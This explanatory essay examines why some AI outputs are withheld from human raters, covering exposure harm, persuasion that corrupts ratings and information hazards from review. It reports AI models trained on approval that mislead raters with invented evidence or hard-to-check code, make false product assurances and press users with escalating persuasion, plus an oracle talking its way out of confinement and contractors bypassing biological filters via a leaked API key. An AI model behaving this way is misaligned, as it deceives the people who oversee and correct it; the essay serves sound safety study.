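# Why some AI outputs should not be shown to human evaluators at all

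## What do human evaluators do, and how can reading an output cause harm?

A human evaluator, or rater, reads, views or runs an AI system's output and records a judgement of it, called a rating or label. Developers rely on these ratings to train the system and to measure how well or how safely it behaves. Nearly all of this work is harmless, such as choosing between two recipes for lentil soup. But some outputs can do damage simply because a person sees them. Raters who read working instructions for a poison keep that knowledge, and those who see a picture of a mutilated body may keep remembering it. This is a reason to keep such outputs away from evaluators, but developers learn about a system's worst outputs mainly by having someone look at them.

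### From one output to a predictor of human judgement

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a September investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors rate replies from OpenAI's ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier requests. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI wants replies that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and it uses the ratings to discourage flattery and replies in which the chatbot presents itself as a person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

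Human evaluators rate outputs in several ways. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes asking raters to choose between two replies, which is simple but may hide how strongly they preferred one. It also describes scores from 1 to 7, which are easy to average, although different people use the scale differently. Raters may also answer a narrower question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how researchers at DeepMind asked raters whether a reply broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. Such a rating is evidence about the output, much like an instrument reading.

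The ratings then train a second model, a predictor of human judgement, whose task is to say how a person would rate an output that no one has rated. The common kind is a reward model. It gives each reply a number, and it learns to give higher numbers to the replies that people preferred. Developers next adjust the AI system so that its replies earn high numbers. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, they look for the version of the system that maximises the average of

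r(x, y) − β · D

Here x is a prompt, y is the system's reply and r(x, y) is the rating that the reward model predicts. D measures how far the system has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, a system trained to maximize predicted ratings tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

No person appears in that expression. For InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and then 31,000 prompts in the stage where the reward model did the scoring. As of 2026, the leading developers repeat such steps over many rounds. With enough computing power, a reward model can score millions of outputs, and nobody has to read them. Paul Christiano's essay *human in the counterfactual loop* describes an extreme version in which a person gives feedback on perhaps one decision in 100,000 and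 the system acts on predicted feedback for every decision.

Safety testing works similarly. For *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, human annotators supply the "ground truth" for the models that grade chatbots' responses.

So a single rating affects the scores of many other outputs. If people don't rate a certain kind of output, the predictor still scores outputs of that kind when it is given them, by extrapolating from the outputs people did rate.

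Collecting ratings also involves repeated exposure, where one exposure means one person seeing one output. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of ratings, required three to five independent annotators for each sample. If each annotator compares two replies, a single sample produces six to ten exposures. Commercial projects add checkers. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reported that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of the others.

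### Who the evaluators are

Many evaluators are crowd workers, who take small tasks from online platforms. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Conditions in rich countries are better, but by less than one would expect. The survey of 160 American data workers in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

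As models improve, developers need raters who know more than the model about at least one subject. Outlier, a subsidiary of the data-labelling company Scale AI, has advertised work for biologists and programmers at $30 to $50 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes lawyers, investment bankers and journalists who grade outputs through brokers such as Mercor, which says it accepts 1% to 2% of applicants. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used annotators with degrees in the relevant subjects for its science questions.

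Red-teamers, by contrast, deliberately try to make a system produce harmful outputs in order to find its faults. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes outside experts whom a company recruits for a project, in-house security teams, and members of the public who hunt for bounties. They all follow much the same routine of posing as a malicious user, getting a harmful reply, documenting how harmful it is, and starting again. In practice, red-teaming overlaps with other evaluation work. A passage of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing together as tasks for crowd workers.

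An ordinary rater meets a dangerous output now and then, usually by accident. A red-teamer who meets none has had an unproductive day.

### Exposure hazard

An exposure hazard is harm that comes from someone seeing an output, whether or not anyone acts on its rating. A long mathematical proof is not an exposure hazard because reading it hurts nobody, even though a rater may spend a week on it and still reach the wrong verdict.

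Many rating problems are of this ordinary sort. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate technical material about nuclear reactors or software exploits may lack the knowledge to judge how harmful it is. It also analyzed one set of harm ratings and found gaps of 100 points between prompts that meant the same thing in different words. Other bad ratings are not caused by reading the output. One contractor told Cox of choosing replies at random, or choosing the worst one on purpose, as sabotage, which spoils the data.

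The distinction between difficult and hazardous outputs matters in practice because developers want more readers, better-qualified readers and longer reading for a difficult output, but each of these can make things worse when the output is hazardous. For example, the virologist best able to judge whether a recipe for a pathogen would work is also best able to follow it.

Exposure hazards differ in what they harm. Some distort the rating, and therefore the system trained on it. Suppose a chatbot proposes a bad investment and defends it so persuasively that the rater, who would have doubted the proposal alone, marks the reply excellent. The reward model learns to score such defences highly, and training then produces more of them. This differs from a task that is merely hard to judge, because the rater would have judged the proposal better without reading the defence.

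In an early paper on the subject, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an extreme case. They suppose that an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, has at least one possible answer that would persuade the people in charge to release it. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and they support it only with some informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another, the supervisor, into letting it out. The oracle players succeeded surprisingly often, but they were human, so other experiments are needed to measure how persuasive real AI systems are. The case also does not quite fit the definition of exposure hazard, because part of the harm depends on someone using the rating. A developer can protect the system in training by throwing away a misled rater's rating, but this does not undo what the rater now believes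 or has been talked into doing.

In other cases, the output harms the evaluator, even though the rating may be sound. Pendse and colleagues quote a 2024 *Boston Globe* piece in which Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong describe their own red-teaming and a dead face, held up by the hair, that they expected to remember "for way too long". Red-teaming may burden people more than viewing alone does, because they have helped to produce the output. According to court documents reported in Dawn, workers who sued Scale AI said they had to converse with a chatbot on questions such as how to poison a person. It is harder to say how often such work causes lasting injury. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that psychological research on red-teamers is limited, and much of the evidence comes from people who moderate social media.

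Showing an output to a rater can endanger people who will never see it, even when the rating is correct and the rater is unharmed. If a chatbot writes out accurate steps for growing a dangerous microbe, a rater may calmly and correctly mark the reply "harmful", but the rater now has the steps. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The number of potential readers can be very large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 while the filters that block help with biological weapons were not running. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, so the episode shows that many people had an opportunity to get such help but is only weak evidence of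 harm.

A milder example is the loss of privacy. The conversations that OpenAI's contractors read sometimes contain personal details, and Cox saw prompts in which the user asked ChatGPT not to share the contents. Any harm to the user occurs as soon as a stranger reads the conversation.

### The argument for withholding

The argument has five steps.

1. A person cannot rate an output without being exposed to it.
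2. Some exposures do harm.
3. For some outputs, the harm of exposure exceeds what the rating is worth.
4. So those outputs should go unrated.
5. But they are often the outputs whose rating matters most.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't specify how much of an output the rater has to see. Partial exposure, such as a blurred picture or a recipe with the quantities removed, is enough for some judgements.

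Developers already acknowledge that reading an output can cause harm. When MLCommons asked people to annotate 2,000 chatbot responses for *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), its guidelines warned that they would see content that "creates a risk of harm" and advised them to take regular breaks.

Most of the dispute belongs at step 3. Write V for the value of the rating, n for the number of people who see the output and h for the average harm of one exposure. The step holds for an output when

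n × h > V

For a typical output V is small, since one rating among tens of thousands barely changes a reward model. The developer controls n. If h stays the same, going from five readers to one cuts the left-hand side by four fifths, but the developer loses the check that several opinions provide. However, h varies between readers. A gruesome image may trouble one rater for months and another not at all. With weapons information, nearly all the expected harm comes from the rare reader who would use it or pass it on. Step 3 is therefore a claim about both the output and its audience, since the same text can be worth showing to one person but not to another.

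Step 4 depends on the unlisted assumption that nothing safer would yield the same knowledge. If a machine judge (an AI model that rates outputs in place of a person) or a check against known facts can provide that knowledge, an output can be rated without being shown to people.

Step 5 does not support the conclusion and, if anything, undermines step 3. If developers learn most from the most hazardous outputs, V is large exactly where h is large, and the inequality may fail in the cases that prompted the argument. Someone who fully accepts step 5 could reasonably conclude that people should read these outputs despite the harm. If step 5 is mostly false, developers lose little by withholding them, and there is little to argue about. Whether the more dangerous outputs are also more useful is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a gory picture and a novel toxin.

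### Three degrees of withholding

Because the harm depends on who reads an output, developers can withhold it from ordinary raters, from everyone except a few cleared specialists, or from everyone.

Some current practices partly protect ordinary raters. In the image study *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters saw the prompt first, had to press a button marked "Show sensitive content" before the picture appeared, and could skip it. Scale AI says it warns workers in advance and lets them stop partway through. These measures help raters who would rather not look, but they don't prevent those who want to look from doing so. OpenAI instructs its contractors to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", which may spare later readers but not the first, who has already seen the output. Protecting the first reader as well requires software that acts before anyone reads the output. OpenAI already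 uses a model to remove personal information from conversations before they reach contractors, though it acknowledges that the model misses some.

Showing an output only to cleared specialists preserves human judgement, reduces the number of readers and lets the developer choose them. But the clearance has to be real. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted someone intent on building a weapon could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors before April 2026. Anthropic's later review of the same traffic came closer to restricting access to cleared specialists, as a model screened the transcripts and staff read 92 of them. Such clearance mainly guards against leaks. Training and support may also make specialists less prone to distress. There is less reason to think a background check makes anyone harder to persuade, so restricting the audience helps least with outputs that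 corrupt the rating by persuading the evaluator.

If an output is withheld from everyone, no person can rate it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a way to keep some feedback. On a small random fraction of occasions, their oracle's answer goes to an automated system and no person ever sees it. Once the facts are known, that system compares them with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions people read the answer and the oracle receives no reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. The design suits questions whose answers a machine can eventually check, such as the price of a share in three months' time. A chatbot's advice to a grieving user can't be checked this way, so a developer who withholds it from everyone has to rely on another machine's rating, often the reward model's estimate.

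## Can a persuasive output compromise the person who rates it?

Persuasive text can spoil ratings in two ways. A rater may misjudge the output itself, like the one won over by a chatbot's defence of a bad investment. A rater may also come to believe something false and apply that belief to other outputs, an effect called carry-over. Persuasion can also move people to act outside the task, at least when little is at stake. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when an AI tried to persuade them than when professional canvassers did.

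A persuasive output can do more damage by distorting a rater's later judgements than by earning one wrong rating. Suppose a rater has a batch of 50 chatbot replies about home heating, 13 of which concern heat pumps. The first heat-pump reply is long and well organised, and it falsely claims that heat pumps stop working below freezing. The rater has never owned a heat pump and marks the reply excellent. If this didn't affect the other ratings, one rating in 50 would be wrong. But if the rater now believes the claim and marks down the other 12 heat-pump replies, all of which correctly recommend the pumps for cold climates, 13 ratings in 50, or 26%, are wrong.

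A developer who spots the false reply and deletes its rating removes only one of the 13 errors. The other 12 look like ordinary low ratings. Because they are all too low, they don't cancel out as careless errors tend to, and the reward model learns to penalise good advice about heat pumps. Extra raters who read the batch in the same order and believe the false reply will make the same errors. If the developer shuffles the order separately for each rater, on average half of the 12 sound replies would come before the false one, so each rater would get about seven ratings wrong instead of 13. Three raters would also disagree on about nine of the 12, which could alert the developer to the problem.

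The example assumes that the false reply fully persuades the rater. Real readers are harder to persuade. Researchers have measured how much harder, though they have studied misjudgement more directly than carry-over.

### Approving wrong answers

The best-known experiment on misjudgement, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, makes the model's wrong answers harder to catch. It used two small models. One answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The other wrote short programs.

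Wen and colleagues trained each model to score well on a stand-in for human approval. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' replies. For the programs, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each story question. Ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that they approved.

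| Task | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain the result either. The trained story model backed its wrong answers with more convincing evidence, including invented statistics. The trained programming model wrote hard-to-follow code that passed the few tests the students thought of.

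Two years later, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported faults in the code that change what the experiment means. The reward models for the story questions never received the story. They scored a question, two possible answers and an argument, so they could not check which answer was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. The model in training received only the opening of each story, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used to check these openings, judged that they held too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions.

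A model in that position can't learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and made up support for it. The flaw was milder in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The code also capped the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students.

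Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version of one set-up, the story questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the failure to learn.

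The correction covers only one of the three set-ups, and nobody has shown the corrected model's answers to human readers, so we don't know how many of its remaining errors they would approve. The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not been given the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids that the reward models lacked. They still think that training on approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that it has already done so in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

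The critique therefore weakens the claim that normal training produces misleading text, at least on the scale Wen and colleagues reported. It does less to weaken the measurements of how people rated answers. Experienced readers who were paid for accuracy approved far more wrong answers when the accompanying text had been shaped to sound right regardless of the truth. The faulty code made such text common, and a competent developer would avoid those faults. But the same condition arises without any bug whenever a rater lacks the facts needed to check an answer.

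### When the system argues back

The evaluators in that experiment read finished outputs. Red-teamers and some other evaluators hold conversations, in which a system can keep arguing when questioned. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for MIT's business school, describes a study of 72 management consultants who entered 4,339 prompts while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation or pointed out problems, it typically defended its original position, and did so more forcefully the more they pushed. It began by adding statistics, moved on to apologies and flattery if the questions continued, and then added claims about its own credibility.

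A study like this can show how GPT-4 responded to professionals who were trying to check its work, but not how much those responses changed their conclusions, because no comparable group put the same challenges to a system that gave neutral replies. The link between the consultants' pushing and GPT-4's selling may also have another explanation. Consultants probably pushed hardest when a recommendation looked doubtful, and doubtful recommendations need the most defending. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may respond to criticism differently.

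Controlled experiments come closer to measuring the effect on the person. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave psychology students questions about physics, probability and logic, then had GPT-4.5 argue for a particular answer in a short text chat. The instructions warned the students that their advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically. In one experiment, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of the students who chatted with it switched, compared with 17% when it only displayed a one-line hint naming the wrong answer.

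Some students learned the correct answer after every question, and this protected them. An assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded them on the last one only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had been right on all four. Students who received no feedback made no such adjustment. They followed the assistant 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

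Most raters, like the students without feedback, don't find out whether they judged correctly. A developer that already knew whether a reply was correct would have less need to pay someone to rate it.

Knowledge also gave students some protection. In their first conversations, about questions they felt sure of, the AI succeeded in 84% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they felt least sure of, it was no more successful when it argued for the truth. This is a reason to match raters to subjects they know, though even when students felt sure, the AI talked them out of a correct answer in more than half of the disagreements where it argued for a falsehood.

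### Changed opinions

A persuasive output affects a rater beyond a single rating only if it changes what the rater thinks. The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is the work by Hackenburg and colleagues that included the charity experiment. It covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the main studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

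The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Many of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

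The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, more so than the number of accurate claims.

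People also could barely tell which persuaders were unreliable. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is worrying because detecting false claims is a large part of a rater's job. However, nobody had asked these people to check anything, and a rater with a search engine and enough time should do better.

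The effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Most raters read static text, which is less persuasive than conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments, in which some people read a single 200-word message instead of chatting. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the static message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The static message still achieved about two thirds of the effect of conversation, or roughly seven points on the 100-point scale. A rater who only reads is therefore less exposed to persuasion than a red-teamer who argues with the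 model, but is still substantially exposed.

Moral judgements may shift too, although the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts on a nine-point scale and discussed some of them with a chatbot. About two weeks later, 47 of them returned and rated the acts again. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8 at the follow-up. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

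The result is hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Ratings in the control condition averaged 5.4 from the start, so they could show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out, but with a sample of 53, the study should be repeated before anyone relies on the finding.

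### From one rating to the next

One rating can influence another without any persuasion. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that an annotator scoring texts for subjectivity noticed a tendency to give a text a lower score after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's remark, but other researchers have reported order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech.

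Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how an AI's errors affect people's own judgements. Participants saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sad. Each participant gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad", and could then change their own.

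The first answer matters most because people gave it before seeing the AI's verdict on that group of faces. Without the AI, they called 49.9% of the groups sad. While working alongside it, they called 56.3% sad, rising to 61.4% by the last block of trials. They had picked up the AI's bias and were applying it to faces it had not yet judged. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports a similar drift in a diagnosis task, where people who received skewed advice increasingly suspected dengue fever even before the next piece of advice arrived.

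People can retain an AI's bias after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified medical samples with a faulty AI kept making the same mistakes as the AI after its help ended, including on samples they had never seen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings prevent this. Participants classified 60 invented tissue samples with the AI's help and then 25 alone. Warnings about errors made them less likely to absorb the AI's bias. But in the experiment that included an unassisted group, people who had received the AI's help made more mistakes than those who had worked alone throughout.

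Participants in these experiments saw an AI's verdicts on dozens or hundreds of similar items, which is closer to slow training than to a rater reading one eloquent reply. None of the experiments tested whether a single false argument about heat pumps changes a rater's next 12 ratings. One reply probably does influence later ratings, since AI text changes opinions and people apply what they absorb from an AI to new cases, but the size of the effect is unknown.

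Asking raters whether an output influenced them probably won't establish whether it did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 annotators choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. On one trial in five, Wu secretly showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the reply they had just rejected. People who so often fail to notice that their choice has been switched can't be relied on to report what influenced it.

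Wu also reversed randomly chosen ratings in a reward model's training data, and found that it took between a sixth and a third of them to halve the strength of the model's preferences. One misled rater in a large project would corrupt far fewer. But errors on close calls do more harm than random errors. Reversing the 30% of ratings that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the same share of clear ones did little harm. Persuasion is likely to change ratings mostly on close calls, and carry-over concentrates the errors in one subject, where a few raters may have supplied most of the data. The usual accuracy check gives little warning, since measured accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when Wu reversed 10% of the ratings.

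### Are the effects too small to matter?

A sceptic can fairly object that the shifts in opinion are modest and fade, and that researchers measured them in volunteers who had agreed to chat about politics.

The effects on a single rating are modest. Seven points out of 100 is less than half a step on a scale from 1 to 7, too little to get a terrible reply rated as excellent. But it can easily decide a choice between two replies of similar quality, and Wu found that errors were most harmful in such choices. Results on political topics may also understate the problem, because people already have opinions about immigration or taxation, whereas a rater may have none about the tensile strength of a bolt. The students Jones and colleagues studied shifted much further on physics puzzles than people usually do on policy.

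Because the effect fades, one output is unlikely to leave a rater with a strong, lasting false belief, so a developer need not retire raters who have read something persuasive. But a rater may finish a batch in an afternoon, so the effect of one output could still carry over to the ratings that follow. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Raters can also see the same claim many times in a week, and nobody yet knows whether that repetition keeps the effect from fading.

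Trained raters may be harder to mislead than volunteers. They work from written guidelines, can often look things up and may have a narrow question to answer. A rater who only has to record whether a reply gave financial advice can do so correctly even if the advice persuaded them. But Wen and colleagues recruited experienced people and paid them for accuracy, and the trained model's outputs still misled them. Nobody has run the large persuasion experiments on professional raters at work, so any figure for them is a guess. It should probably be lower than the headline numbers, because the Hackenburg and Jones studies used AI systems instructed to persuade, while most outputs that raters see come from systems with no such instruction.

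Optimising a system against ratings can train it to mislead people even if nobody asked it to. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small Llama models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training to satisfy users. When one of the models had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% of the time after. When it had information that the feature was missing, false assurances rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs about the products and concluded that training had made it less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about what the truth was.

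This evidence is limited to small models and to customers' immediate satisfaction, which a pleasant falsehood can win more easily than it can win a careful annotator's approval. But it shows how a weakness shared by many raters can become a pattern in the system's behavior. That could happen even if the weakness shifts each rating by only a few points, as long as the shift is always in the same direction.

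Experiments that deliberately select for persuasion show roughly how much more persuasive a model's replies can become. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion, then used it to pick the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For a small Llama model, this raised the effect of a conversation on opinion from about six points to nine. Across the small and large Llama models tested this way, the method also lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. A normal reward model is trained to score quality, so it should select for persuasion less efficiently.

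These results give little support to the extreme case that Armstrong and O'Rourke considered, in which one answer is enough to win over the people in charge. Persuasive outputs seem to bias raters' judgement without controlling it, and several remedies are less drastic than hiding the output. A developer can show raters the answer without the argument for it. It can cap the length of replies, since holding the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by about four points. It can also include questions with known answers and tell raters promptly how they did, since this kind of feedback helped Jones and colleagues' students. Machine judges are another option, although they can be persuaded too.

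The remedies don't work when the argument is itself the output, as with a political essay or a proposal for a company's strategy, and no later fact will settle who was right. Such an output may still meet the condition for withholding, n × h > V, but mostly because V is small, since a rating of how convincing an essay was gives the developer little information about whether it was correct.

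## How does dangerous technical information spread through review?

Reviewing an output means copying it and showing it to someone, so dangerous technical information can spread much further than persuasive text, which mainly affects the person who reads it.

### What makes information hazardous

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguished several forms of dangerous information. A data hazard is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details, since a capable person can work those out. Sometimes just learning that something is possible creates the risk. An attention hazard arises when someone points out information that is already public but unusually potent.

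A rater who reads accurate steps for making a poison has been exposed to a data hazard. Idea hazards matter in review because AI systems often get details wrong. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it leaves out a recipe that fails, but the recipe may still contain a sound idea despite its bad arithmetic. Review can even correct the recipe. If a chatbot proposes a synthesis that would fail at one step, and a chemist rating the reply explains in the comment box what to do instead, the developer then holds a comment more dangerous than the reply.

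Raters create an attention hazard when they sort outputs by how dangerous they are. A thief who copies a million unlabelled chatbot replies has to search them for the dangerous ones, but if raters have already marked the 40 worst, the thief can start there. Bostrom makes a similar point about defensive research, where experts who identify the most potent ways of doing harm shorten an adversary's search through countless options.

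Public statements about biological weapons have probably encouraged others to pursue them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites accounts in which Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons suggested to Japan that the weapons were useful, and Japan then developed its own. Al-Qaeda likewise began a biological programme after Americans expressed concern about bioterrorism.

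Lewis and colleagues also explain that biological information is most hazardous when it adds a lot to what people can already find. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the most dangerous piece is the one that is hardest to discover, which may be a laboratory skill that nobody has written down. They also tie the danger to who could act on the information. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, but one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. The danger can also change over time, since a software flaw loses its value once everyone has patched it, while a method for growing a pathogen can become more dangerous as the necessary techniques get cheaper.

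### Where the copies go

When a chatbot reply with working instructions for growing a dangerous microbe is sent for rating, it appears on a rater's screen, often in the rater's home, where anyone with a phone can photograph it. The rater also remembers some of it. The rating platform stores the reply, the logs may contain another copy, and backups preserve both. If an outside vendor supplies the raters, the vendor may also hold a copy. People who check the rating see the reply too. If the developer trains on the rating, the reply enters a dataset that engineers copy between machines, and a model trained on that dataset may later reproduce it for a user. Researchers may also base a question in a public benchmark on it.

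A developer can delete most of the copies it controls, but not what people remember. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described this problem in a 2022 paper, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their software normally steered away from toxic molecules. For a conference on the misuse of science, they had it look for toxic ones instead, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold. These included known nerve agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them, so many of the predictions may be wrong. They observed that they could erase the molecules but not their own knowledge of how to recreate them.

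Developers can also overlook review as a route for leaks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the company's human feedback platforms, although the biological filters there had been off since May 2025. A software flag meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the logging that would have sent worrying conversations to reviewers. The company still had the raw transcripts, including the hazardous material, but had not been monitoring them.

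When Anthropic later screened the conversations, its model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62 from other sources. This kind of search can identify people who asked for dangerous information, but not anyone who photographed it on a screen.

Keeping material out of training sets is also difficult. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review part of its August 2026 risk report. According to the published review, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into training data. Those evaluations may not have contained dangerous information, but developers need the same kind of mechanism to keep weapons transcripts out.

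### How likely is a leak?

Suppose n people read a hazardous output, and each leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. One reader keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all n keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Readers | Chance of a leak if p = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.003% |
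| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 39% |

Here n is the number of people who see a particular output, since most of the roughly 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's feedback platforms presumably never saw working instructions for a weapon. The value of p is a guess, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. A rater could leak an output through carelessness, for example by including a screenshot in a forum post about work, though few would knowingly help a terrorist.

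Some raters break rules. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, but the company found out from an outside tip. Nothing in the report suggests that the contractors wanted weapons information.

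The formula assumes that readers leak independently, which is often false. For example, they may all use the same platform. If there is a 2% chance that someone breaks into that platform, cutting the number of readers from 1,000 to three reduces the total risk from 64% to 2.3%. Removing the last three readers would barely help, because the platform's 2% risk would remain.

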